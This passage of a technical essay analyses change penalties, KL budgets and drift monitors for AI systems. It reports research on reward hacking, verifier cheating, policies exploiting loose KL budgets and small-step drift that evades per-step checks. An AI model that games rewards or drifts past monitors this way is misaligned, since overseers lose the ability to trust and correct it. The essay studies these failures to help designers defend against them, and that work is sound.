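Comparison with the previous version permits drift. Suppose a developer lets each update diverge from the version before it by at most 0.01 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the total variation distance between the two is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01}{2}} \approx 0.071$$

In the worst case these distances add up. After fifteen updates the bound is 1.06, but total variation cannot exceed 1, so the limit on each update no longer restricts the total change.

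A real sequence could come close to this. A model that refuses 10% of some class of requests can reach 90% in 14 updates without exceeding the limit of 0.01 nats per update. The 14 divergences add up to no more than 0.14 nats, but the last version's divergence from the first is about 1.76 nats. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so splitting a large move into many small ones reduces the total.

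Comparing each version with the original prevents this. A limit of 0.1 nats from the original would block the fourth update, with the refusal rate at about a quarter. It would block the update whether refusals rose because of drift or as a correct response to a wave of fraudulent requests.

This is a drawback of a fixed baseline, and adjusting the penalty weight doesn't always remove it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the problem in training, where a policy that has to stay close to a mediocre reference stays mediocre, but a lower penalty weight lets it exploit mistakes in the reward.

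*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test of whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a frozen safe policy and a policy that exploited a faulty reward. The test compared these three policies in each of four small simulated worlds. The penalty grew with the difference between how often a policy visited each situation and how often the frozen policy did. In one world, no weight produced the desired ranking in any of ten runs, under any of four versions of the test. In the most favourable world, a suitable weight existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the version. The penalty can fail because it measures only distance from the frozen policy, and a genuine improvement can move a policy as far from it as cheating does.

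A designer who uses a fixed baseline also has to make sure it doesn't change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Providers can replace the model behind a name without telling anyone, so a designer who builds on someone else's model should store the baseline's answers to a test set rather than rely on querying it again.

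### What side-effect penalties can teach

Research on side effects has compared baselines more systematically. Its aim is to stop an agent from disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent this reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the task reward for action *a<sub>t</sub>* in state *s<sub>t</sub>*, and *d* measures how far the next state of the world is from a baseline state *s′*. This has the same form as a change penalty, but it compares states of the world instead of the system's outputs. They tried three baselines.

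The first baseline is the starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it, while the agent only has to walk to its goal. An eaten dish can't be restored, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone and scored 0.8, where 1 is ideal. With this baseline and either of two measures that account for the size of a change, the agent interfered and scored 0.

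The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In a second world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The saved vase counts as a deviation at every later step because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

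Krakovna and colleagues prefer the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. This penalises each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. But it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing breaks at that moment, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline already includes the broken vase. They therefore simulate the future with and without the latest action, keeping the agent inactive afterwards in both cases, and compare the results. With this baseline and a measure that took account of the size of the effects, the agent avoided every failure in these tests.

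For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight penalty weights by scoring the agent on the designer's true preferences, and they gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The failures are better evidence than the successes, because bad baselines failed despite this help and a good baseline might need it to succeed.

The three baselines have rough counterparts for a penalty on outputs:

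| Side-effect baseline | Counterpart for outputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | First output or first version | The system resists real changes in the situation |
| Inaction since the start | What a fixed trusted policy would do now | A justified departure costs something at every step, which favours going back too early |
| Inaction at the latest step | Previous output | Small moves add up to drift |

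One clear advantage of a trusted policy over the other two is that its output changes with the situation. A trusted driving policy turns the wheel on a bend, so a system isn't penalised for following the road, whereas a penalty based on the previous steering angle would apply at every bend.

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a car on a winding road to show that "do nothing" can be a poor default. If the driver does nothing, the car will crash and any coffee in it will spill, so the agent is not penalised for spilling the coffee. They suggest "follow the road" as a better default but point out that such defaults are hard to define without reference to a task. This difficulty matters less to the designer of a particular product, who knows the task and can use a simple controller as the default.

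Delayed effects remain a problem for every baseline in the table. If an agent schedules a mass deletion for midnight, a penalty on outputs applies only to the short command it issued, not to the deletion.

### A budget for each change of policy

A developer can also widen the limit gradually. One proposal, from a forum discussion on cautious AI deployment, is to let each new policy diverge a little further, in KL terms, from a policy already known to be safe. The developer would give the system more work without close supervision at the same pace. A reply reframed this as a limit on the KL divergence of each policy change, and objected that such a limit restrains random error but not an optimiser. The danger may lie in a small part of the policy, so every safe policy may have an unsafe one nearby, and optimisation may find it.

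Recasting the proposal changes it, because a budget for each change lets drift through and a limit measured from one safe policy does not. The objection applies to both, however. Its force depends on the size of the budget and on how rare the bad action is under the baseline. The table gives the highest probability a single action can reach if the policy spends its whole budget on it:

| Budget in nats | Action had probability 1 in 1,000 | Action had probability 1 in 1,000,000 |
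|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |

Random error would usually spread the same budget over thousands of actions, most of them harmless. An optimiser can use all of it on the one action that advances its objective, and 0.1 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million action about 12,000 times more likely. That brings its probability to about 1.2%, which even an optimiser cannot exceed within this budget.

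*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that learn from an automatic checker. Keeping a model close to a reference limits how much more often it cheats the checker, but cheating stays rare only if the reference rarely cheated and the limit is tight.

A KL penalty also doesn't favour honest success over cheating. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves this for a checker that gives every accepted answer the same reward. The best policy under the penalty is

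$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*. All accepted answers grow by the same factor, so cheating keeps the share of accepted answers that it had in the reference. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of the reference model's answers, and one accepted answer in 50 cheats. Cheating then makes up 0.2% of all answers. If training raises acceptance to 94%, cheating rises to about 1.9%.

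#### When the reward contains extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that even a tiny divergence budget can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. If a policy takes some action a fraction α of the time, and the baseline took it with a much smaller probability *q*, the divergence is roughly α ln(α/*q*).

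Suppose that under the baseline a reward of at least *t* has probability 1/*t*². A reward of a million has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that obtains it once in 100,000 attempts gains 10 in average reward and diverges from the baseline by about 0.00016 nats. With more extreme rewards, a policy can make the same gain while diverging even less. If the probability fell off exponentially, as e<sup>−*t*</sup>, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

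The paper's tests of two openly available reward models suggest that this is not yet a practical problem. Their rewards looked light-tailed. The highest-scoring text that an automated search found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. According to the paper, future rewards may behave differently. Capping the reward removes this particular failure.

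#### When the baseline only imitates a trusted policy

Cohen and colleagues' argument applies even without extreme rewards. They consider a baseline that has learnt to predict trusted people by weighing many possible explanations of their behaviour, giving simpler ones more weight. For every explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and then predicts behaviour that seeks maximal reward.

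If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the twin needs only a few more bits of description than the original. If it needs 20 more, it starts with at least about a millionth of the original's weight. Past data cannot reduce that ratio, because the two make identical predictions until the event. A policy that follows the twins after the event therefore diverges from the baseline by at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however long it runs. More training data helps only by making simple new events scarcer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

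They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a teacher and was rewarded according to how positive its student's replies sounded. Another copy played the student, and the original model was the baseline. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), over which the teacher could diverge from the baseline by a total of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student earned the teacher a neutral reward of 0.5. Once the conversation had gone silent, the baseline also predicted more silence, so nearly all the divergence came in the first few replies. A different language model compared transcripts and judged the baseline's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time.

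The outcome was bad teaching rather than a disaster, and the experiment didn't test every step of the theory. But Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think of the budget in terms of its total. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens sounds strict, because it allows only 0.08 nats per token. When they lengthened the conversations and kept the total the same, silence was at least as frequent, even though the allowance per token fell.

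Their proposed remedy is a more cautious baseline. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation that is still plausible, and it asks a person for help with whatever probability is left over. If three plausible explanations give an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the baseline gives it 0%, and no finite limit on departure from the baseline would allow that action. With high probability, a system that stays close to this baseline stays at least as close to the behaviour of the trusted people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute the baseline for a large model, and a system using it would sometimes interrupt its work to ask for help.

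On this evidence, the objection holds when the budget is generous or the baseline merely imitates a trusted policy. It is too strong when a tight budget limits the total change from a policy that almost never takes the dangerous action. That protection is lost if each update gets a new budget, because the action's probability can rise again with each update.

### Catching drift

A designer can limit how far each output moves from the previous one and separately check the total distance from a fixed baseline. The limit on each step should apply automatically, while the check on total distance should trigger a review by a person. The reviewer decides whether the system has drifted or adapted, then either restores an earlier version or approves the current one as the new baseline so that legitimate change can continue.

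*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) shows why rules about single actions can't detect a shift among permitted actions. Its simulated agent gradually moved from safe tools to riskier permitted ones, and the share of safe tools fell from 75% to 15% over 200 steps. A rule that checked each action never fired, because every action was allowed. A comparison with the agent's early behaviour flagged the change after about 126 steps, when the share of safe tools had already fallen to about 37%. The tool choices came from a scripted stand-in for a language model, which made the drift much more regular than real drift would be.

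The standard way to detect a small, persistent shift sooner is the CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total *S*:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the latest reading and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold *h*. Suppose a team measures a model's refusal rate every week on a fixed set of requests and records how many percentage points it lies above the original rate. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, eight weeks might look like this:

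| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points above original rate | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Running total *S* | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The alarm comes in week 8. A rule that required a single reading to reach 3 points would not have triggered by then. If the team entered week-to-week changes instead of differences from the baseline, the running total would never pass 0.5, because the steps are too small to build up after the allowance is subtracted. The team also needs a second running total to catch a fall in refusals.

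In theory, CUSUM is close to the fastest possible test for a given rate of false alarms, but only if the user knows how readings are distributed before and after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to detect when a language model starts making things up. One version took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, far longer than the theoretical minimum, because it wrongly assumed that its 33 measurements had bell-shaped distributions.

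Settings may not transfer between models either. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule tuned on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on another signal detected 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that had not drifted. A team should therefore retune *k* and *h* for each model, using runs in which nothing has changed and runs with deliberately introduced drift.

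#### The drift index in *SAHOO*

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, apply a check on total change to a system that repeatedly improves its own answers. They are concerned with alignment drift, the possibility that small departures from the intended goals compound over many rounds of self-improvement. Their Goal Drift Index combines four differences between the first response and the current one:

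$$0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}}$$

The semantic part of the index is a distance between embeddings, the lexical part compares vocabulary, the structural part covers features such as length and layout, and the distributional part compares collections of recent responses. The weights come from responses that human reviewers had marked as drifting or not drifting, and the process stops when the index passes 0.44. Every comparison is with the initial model, so the index also captures drift that builds up in small steps.

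Sahoo and colleagues ran a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each. Scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.354. They conclude that their safeguards let the model improve while staying aligned. But they had no comparison group that improved without the safeguards, and say only that such a group would probably have drifted more. The results therefore don't show whether the monitoring prevented drift or there was much drift to prevent.

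Two other details weaken the evidence. The reported share of tasks that converged is 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations of the rules on acceptable answers, 91 of them fabrications, while their average index was well below the threshold.

That last result fits how the index works. If one word in a 100-word answer changes from "safe" to "unsafe", the lexical part adds about 0.001 and the structural part almost nothing, so detection depends on how far the embedding moves. Sahoo and colleagues warn that the index can't detect a problem already present in the initial model. Running the same tasks while recording the index, but not using it to stop anything, would show whether a high value predicts bad answers and how much drift there is without intervention.

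## Choosing the form and weight of the penalty

Once the designer has a measure and a baseline, they must still choose how the penalty grows with the size of a change and how heavily to weight it. Both choices are easiest to see in a system whose output is a single number *x*, such as a dose or a speed. Let θ be the output the situation requires, *p* the previous output, and (*x* − θ)² the task loss. The gap the system has to close is the distance between θ and *p*. Assume at first that the system plans only one step ahead.

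### How each form responds

With a squared penalty, the system minimises (*x* − θ)² + λ(*x* − *p*)². The slope of this sum is zero at

$$x = \frac{\theta + \lambda p}{1 + \lambda}$$

The system therefore closes a share 1/(1 + λ) of the gap at every step, whatever the gap's size. With λ = 3, it closes a quarter. It responds to every small change in the target but never fully reaches the target.

An absolute penalty, λ|*x* − *p*|, behaves differently. Moving towards the target lowers the task cost at a rate of twice the remaining distance, while the penalty rises at the constant rate λ. If the gap is λ/2 or less, any move would add more penalty than it removes in task cost, so the system stays where it is. Otherwise it moves at once to a point λ/2 short of the target and stays there. A flat penalty of λ for any change is cruder still. The system moves all the way to the target if the squared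 gap exceeds λ, and otherwise doesn't move.

A threshold penalty applies only to the part of a change that exceeds an allowance *c*. The system closes gaps up to *c* immediately. If the gap is between *c* and *c* + λ/2, the system moves by exactly *c* and leaves the rest for later steps. If the gap is larger, it first moves to λ/2 short of the target, then covers the remaining distance in steps of at most *c*, which are not penalised. Jia and colleagues' penalty on vasopressor doses had this form, with an allowance of 0.75.

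With a rate limit of *r* per step, the system needs gap/*r* steps, rounded up, to complete a change, however urgent the change is. A total budget caps the sum of all changes over a period, so the system can make a jump of any size that fits the remaining budget, but it can't change further in that period once the budget is used up.

Suppose the target suddenly moves by 10 and stays there:

| Form | Largest single move | Gap after 1 step | After 3 | After 5 |
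|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, λ = 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Absolute, λ = 3 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Threshold, λ = 3 beyond *c* = 2 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate limit of 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Total budget of 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute penalty hardly restrains the jump. If the target moved by 100, the system would jump by 98.5. This form mainly suppresses the constant small adjustments that wear out motors and servers. A squared penalty cuts a jump of 100 to 25, but it adds a penalty of only 0.03 for a change of 0.1, so it barely discourages small adjustments. A designer who picks an absolute penalty because it is simple may get very little protection against sudden shifts.

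The forms also differ in how they treat a large change made in small pieces. With λ = 3, the squared penalty is 300 for one move of 10 and 30 in total for ten moves of 1. The absolute penalty is 30 in both cases. A flat penalty of 3 per change gives 3 for the single move and 30 for the ten moves. The penalty should grow as the harm grows. If doubling the size of a jump roughly quadruples the harm, the penalty should be squared. If the harm comes from the act of switching, as when a server powers down, a flat penalty is a closer match. If changes below some size do no harm, the penalty should have a threshold at that size.

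Some designers cap the penalty so that it can't outweigh the task reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) gives a robot a bounded bonus for steadiness, which decays exponentially as the change in a joint's command grows. If the full bonus is 1 and the decay constant is 0.1, a change of 0.1 reduces the bonus by 0.63 and a change of 0.5 reduces it by 0.99. Larger changes barely reduce it further, so the bonus is reasonable for discouraging jitter but poor at preventing violent movements.

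A budget for total movement needs a rule for how to use it. *Online Convex Optimization with Continuous Switching Constraint* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2021) studies such a budget and contrasts it with a rate limit and with a cap on the number of switches. When the budget is tight, the paper's algorithm divides it evenly, so no step can exceed the budget divided by the number of steps. A budget of 15 over 1,000 steps then permits moves of at most 0.015. This serves the paper's aim of a worst-case guarantee, but it turns the budget into a severe rate limit and rules out the single large move that a budget would otherwise allow.

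Using the budget too freely is also risky. If readings of the target have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, a system that follows every reading moves by about 1.1 per step because of noise alone. It would use up a budget of 15 in about 13 steps and then be unable to respond to anything.

### Planning ahead under the same penalty

With λ = 3, a system that looks one step ahead has 75% of the gap left after one step, 42% after three and 24% after five. It closes the gap slowly partly because it ignores later losses.

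A planner counts those losses. Goel and Wierman (2019), in *An Online Algorithm for Smoothed Regression and LQR Control*, set out the problem it faces, which is to minimise task costs plus squared charges added up over all steps. Suppose the target has shifted once and the planner knows that it will stay put. Write *e<sub>t</sub>* for the gap left after step *t*. Setting the slope of the total to zero for each output gives

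$$\lambda e_{t+1} - (1 + 2\lambda)\, e_t + \lambda e_{t-1} = 0$$

If every step leaves the same share ρ of the gap, this becomes λρ² − (1 + 2λ)ρ + λ = 0. For λ = 3, the solution below 1 is about 0.57, so the planner closes about 43% of the gap per step instead of 25%.

| | Left after 1 step | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 75% | 42% | 24% |
| Plans ahead | 57% | 18% | 6% |

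For a gap of 1, the planner incurs a change penalty of 0.83 and a task loss of 0.47, a total of 1.30. The short-sighted system incurs a change penalty of only 0.43 but a task loss of 1.29, a total of 1.71. The planner therefore does better on the objective. But its first jump is 1.7 times as large, and the designer may have chosen λ = 3 with the smaller jump in mind. Slowing the planner to 25% per step requires raising its weight to 12. In general, a planner needs a weight of λ(1 + λ) to match a short-sighted system with weight λ.

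Moving a penalty from one part of a system to another can therefore change its effect. A rule that subtracts the penalty while choosing each action ignores later steps. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on a reward that includes the penalty learns to maximise the total over time, so it behaves more like the planner. Even if each later step counts for 10% less than the one before, such a policy closes about 41% of the gap per step when λ = 3.

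Planning weakens an absolute penalty even more. The penalty applies once, when the system moves, but the move reduces the task loss at every step until the target changes. A system that plans for the target to stay fixed for *N* steps stops λ/(2*N*) short of it instead of λ/2. With λ = 3 and ten steps, the lasting error falls from 1.5 to 0.15.

Targets that move steadily cause a different kind of lag. Under a squared penalty, a short-sighted system settles behind the target by λ times the distance the target moves per step, so with λ = 3 it stays three steps' movement behind. Goel and Wierman prove a bound of the same kind for their own algorithm. An absolute penalty leaves the system λ/2 behind, however fast the target moves. A rate limit causes no lag while the target moves slower than *r*, but above that speed the system falls further behind at every step.

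### What smoothing gains when readings are noisy

So far the penalty has only slowed the system at its task. It can also improve the system's performance, because readings of the target usually contain errors that the system shouldn't follow.

Suppose each reading has an independent error with variance σ², and at each step there is a chance *q* that the true target jumps up or down by *g*. For a short-sighted system with a squared penalty, the average squared distance from the true target is

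$$\frac{\sigma^2 + q\,g^2 \lambda^2}{1 + 2\lambda}$$

The first term is the noise that gets through, and with λ = 3 it is only a seventh of what it would be without the penalty. The second is the cost of responding late to real jumps. The sum is smallest when

$$\lambda(1 + \lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2}{q\,g^2}$$

The best weight therefore rises with the noise and falls with the size and frequency of real shifts. The table takes σ = 1 and *g* = 5, with the lowest loss in each row in bold:

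| Target jumps, on average, once every | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 1.00 | **0.50** | 0.79 | 2.18 |
| 300 steps | 1.00 | 0.36 | **0.25** | 0.41 |
| 2,250 steps | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.16 | **0.10** |

Setting the weight too high is worse than setting it too low. A weight of 1 in the calmest setting still removes two-thirds of the loss, while a weight of 9 in the busiest setting does more than twice as much damage as having no penalty. A designer who is unsure how often the target moves should lean towards the lower weight, unless the jumps themselves cause harm that the task cost doesn't include.

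The frequency of real shifts in past data may also be a bad guide to their future frequency. A team that tunes λ on a quiet year will get a high value, and the system will then adapt slowly when conditions start to change. A low average can also hide slow adjustment after a shift. With λ = 9, the best choice in the bottom row, the system is still 3 units from the target five steps after a jump of 5.

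### Setting the weight

When a designer can price the harm a jump causes, such as wear on a server, that price sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a server costs $6,000 and survives 20,000 power cycles, so each cycle costs $0.30. If an idle server uses $0.015 of electricity an hour, powering it down saves money only when it will be idle for more than 20 hours. The same method works for accidents if the designer multiplies the cost of an accident by the chance that a jump of a given size causes one. Pricing jumps of several sizes shows which form the penalty should take as well as how heavy it should be.

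Many harms have no credible price. The designer can then start from the longest delay that the people affected could tolerate. If no more than a share φ of the gap may remain after *n* steps, a short-sighted system with a squared penalty needs

$$\lambda \le \frac{\varphi^{1/n}}{1 - \varphi^{1/n}}$$

Closing 90% of the gap within ten steps requires a weight of at most 3.86, and closing it within five requires at most 1.71. For a planner, the denominator in the formula for the limit is squared, which raises the limits to about 18.8 and 4.6. For an absolute penalty, the limit depends on the lasting error instead, and λ must be at most twice the error the designer can accept.

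When the penalty is meant to give people time to intervene, the delay also has a minimum. Suppose a monitor needs three steps to raise the alarm, and no more than half of a faulty shift should have happened by then. The same formula with the inequality reversed gives a weight of at least 3.85, which is barely low enough to close 90% of a legitimate gap in ten steps. If legitimate changes must be 90% complete in five steps, no weight meets both requirements, and the designer would need a faster monitor or an exemption for emergencies.

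The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the task cost and the length of each step. If the task cost becomes ten times as steep, a system with λ = 3 closes 77% of the gap in one step instead of 25%. When the objective really does become steeper in an emergency, the system therefore speeds up by itself, which is an advantage over a rate limit. But multiplying all the rewards by ten also removes most of the penalty's effect, even though λ has not changed. If engineers halve the time between steps, they have to raise λ from 3 to about 6.5 to keep the same response in real time.

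#### Sweeping the weight

Formulas for a single number with a simple task cost give a starting point for the penalty weight, λ. For a trained system, the designer should then try a range of weights, including zero, and plot the number of jumps large enough to cause harm against task loss. The size of the penalised quantity is a poor substitute for this count, because any working optimiser will reduce it as λ rises, even if harmful jumps don't become rarer.

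*Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a small sweep of this kind. A simulated robot arm attaches a leg to a table, choosing at each step among actions it planned at different moments. It incurs a squared penalty when the chosen action departs from the continuation of the previous plan, so it can move quickly without penalty as long as it follows that plan.

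| λ | Success rate | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 0.1417 |
| 0.01 | 74.4% | 0.1253 |
| 0.05 | 67.5% | 0.1058 |

The middle weight does better than zero on both measures, so there is no reason to choose zero. Choosing between the other two means weighing about 7 points of success against a 16% cut in acceleration. If training had already found the most successful policy, a penalty could not have raised the success rate. The rise at 0.01 therefore suggests that the penalty helped training find steadier behaviour, though the table has no margins of error and a single lucky run could produce the same pattern. *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026), which tests a system that adjusts a box around an object in an image, also reports that performance on new cases does not consistently rise or fall as the weight increases.

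Comparing two forms of penalty requires testing each at a range of weights. *Athena-WBC* (2026) tests smoothing methods on a controller for humanoid robots. Among the added penalties, Mysore and colleagues' penalty on differences between actions gave the most accurate movement, while a penalty on changes in those differences, which does not penalise steady motion, gave much smoother control. But each result holds only at the weight tested, and a heavier version of the first penalty might have given results similar to the second's.

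### When the weight is too high

The simplest way for a system to avoid the penalty is never to change its behaviour. Under a short-sighted absolute penalty, the system never moves once λ exceeds twice the largest gap that can arise. A squared penalty has no such threshold, but with λ = 100 the system needs about 70 steps to close half of a gap, which in many uses is effectively the same as not moving.

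In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a drone in simulation to pick up objects with a hook. The task's reward terms had a total weight of 0.6, and they tried penalty weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0. When the penalty covered every change in the drone's commands, the drone learned the task only at 0.02, and training later became unstable. When the penalty covered only the part of a change above a threshold, the drone succeeded at all three weights. The arithmetic of the two forms suggests why. Raising the weight of a plain absolute penalty widens the range of gaps that the system ignores, until it ignores all of them, whereas a threshold penalty can at worst become a rate limit set at the threshold.

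Whether a weight is too high also depends on the task. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) trained simulated characters to imitate movements. A large penalty on changes in action slowed learning but improved the imitation, except for the backflip, which the character failed to learn. A sweep that averages over many tasks could easily hide such a failure, so the designer should also report the result for the task that needs the fastest change. Part of the problem arises during training, because a heavy penalty can keep a policy from discovering rewarding actions. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises the weight gradually for this reason.

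Language models collapse similarly under other kinds of penalty. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap. They trained a model to prove theorems, penalising steps that produced errors but giving no reward for finishing a proof. In all three training runs, the model's success fell to essentially zero, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding a credit for progress rescued one of three runs.

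A penalty can reduce harmful actions without making a model less active. In a test on computer administration tasks, Li and Shi kept the reward for success and penalised destructive commands. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The model solved only around a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the test provides little evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a more capable system's performance.

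Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a small language model to write social media posts and penalised it for echoing the prompt, repetition and several other faults. The penalties added up to more than the usual reward of 0.1 to 0.8, and the model collapsed into trivial output, copying familiar text, including its own instructions. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommend keeping the maximum total below half of the typical reward. This limit is a rule of thumb from early training runs, not a measured threshold, and their own reduced maximum of 0.85 exceeds it.

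None of these language-model penalties targeted change itself, but change penalties are, if anything, more vulnerable to the same problem, because a system can always avoid them by repeating its previous output. Li and Shi advise penalising specific bad actions and never the mere lack of progress. A penalty on every change, good or bad, ignores that advice, while one that applies only above the size at which change becomes harmful comes closer to following it.

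The designer can catch the collapse before release by comparing the penalised system with a dummy that always repeats its first output, using test cases where the target moves. If the two have nearly the same task loss, the penalty weight is too high.

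## What the theory of switching costs guarantees

To calculate the best penalty weight, a designer needs to know how often and how far the target moves, information that is often unavailable. Theorists who study switching costs therefore assume nothing about the future. They imagine an opponent who chooses the task costs one step at a time to make the system do as badly as possible. As before, the system sees each task cost before it acts. The theorists compare its total cost, including switching, with that of a planner who knew the whole sequence in advance.

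### Two modes and a switching cost of 10

*An Optimal On-Line Algorithm for Metrical Task System* (1992), by Allan Borodin, Nathan Linial and Michael Saks, sets out a very general version of the problem. A metrical task system has *n* states, such as operating modes, and the distance between two states is the cost of switching between them. Switching costs the same in both directions, and going through a third state never costs less than switching directly. A task can cost any amount in any state.

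Suppose, for example, that an assistant has a normal mode and a cautious mode, and that switching between them costs 10. At each step, one mode is wrong for the conditions and costs 1, while the other costs nothing. The assistant counts how much more its current mode has cost than the other would have since the last switch. When this excess reaches 10, it switches modes and restarts the count.

Suppose conditions change once, and the normal mode becomes the wrong one. If the change lasts six steps, the assistant stays in that mode and loses 6, and a planner could do no better. If it lasts longer than ten steps, the assistant loses 10 by waiting and another 10 by switching, while a planner switches at once and loses only 10. The assistant's total loss is therefore at most twice the planner's.

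An opponent who reverses the conditions after every switch does more damage. Over 1,000 steps, the assistant is always in the wrong mode, which costs 1,000, and its 100 switches cost another 1,000. A planner who stays in the normal mode throughout is wrong half the time, which costs 500, so the assistant's total cost is four times the planner's.

Waiting until the excess reaches 20 brings the ratio down to 3, because the assistant then switches only 50 times:

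| Excess at which the assistant switches | Ratio after one lasting change | Assistant's total over 1,000 steps of reversals | Planner's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2,000 | 500 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 | 1,500 | 500 | 3 |
| 40 | 5 | 1,250 | 250 | 5 |

The assistant that waits until 40 has the lowest total but the worst ratio. Its ratio is the worst because conditions now reverse so rarely that the planner can halve its own total by following them. A competitive ratio measures how much the system loses by not knowing the future, rather than its total loss.

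Borodin and colleagues prove that the best ratio a deterministic rule can guarantee is 2*n* − 1, which is 3 for two modes. *The generalized work function algorithm is competitive for the generalized 2-server problem* (2011) names the work function algorithm as a rule that achieves this ratio for any number of states. For each state, the algorithm calculates the lowest total cost a planner could have incurred so far and ended there. It then moves to the state for which this total plus the cost of switching to it is lowest. In the example, a planner who ends in the cautious mode has incurred a switching cost of at least 10, and switching the assistant to that mode would add another 10. The algorithm therefore keeps the assistant in the normal mode at least until that mode has cost 20.

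The guarantee soon becomes too loose to be useful as the number of states grows. The guaranteed limit would be 49 times the planner's cost for the 25 dose combinations in the sepsis system, and 1,999 times for a system with 1,000 possible outputs.

Choosing at random helps a great deal when all switches cost the same. *Metrical Task Systems with Online Machine Learned Advice* (2020) describes the method that Borodin and colleagues proposed, which works in phases. The system stays in a state until that state's task costs since the start of the phase add up to one switching cost. It then jumps at random to a state that has not yet reached this limit, and a new phase begins when none is left. If *k* states remain below the limit, the chance that the next one to reach it is the one the system occupies is only 1/*k*. The expected number of switches per phase is therefore

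$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

For 1,000 states this is about 7.5. The task cost that comes with each switch is at most the cost of the switch itself, and a planner incurs at least one switching cost per phase, so the ratio is at most about 15 instead of 1,999. This bound holds only if the opponent cannot foresee the random choices. A deployed system that picked its next mode at random would also be hard to test and even harder to explain.

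### When the actions lie on a scale

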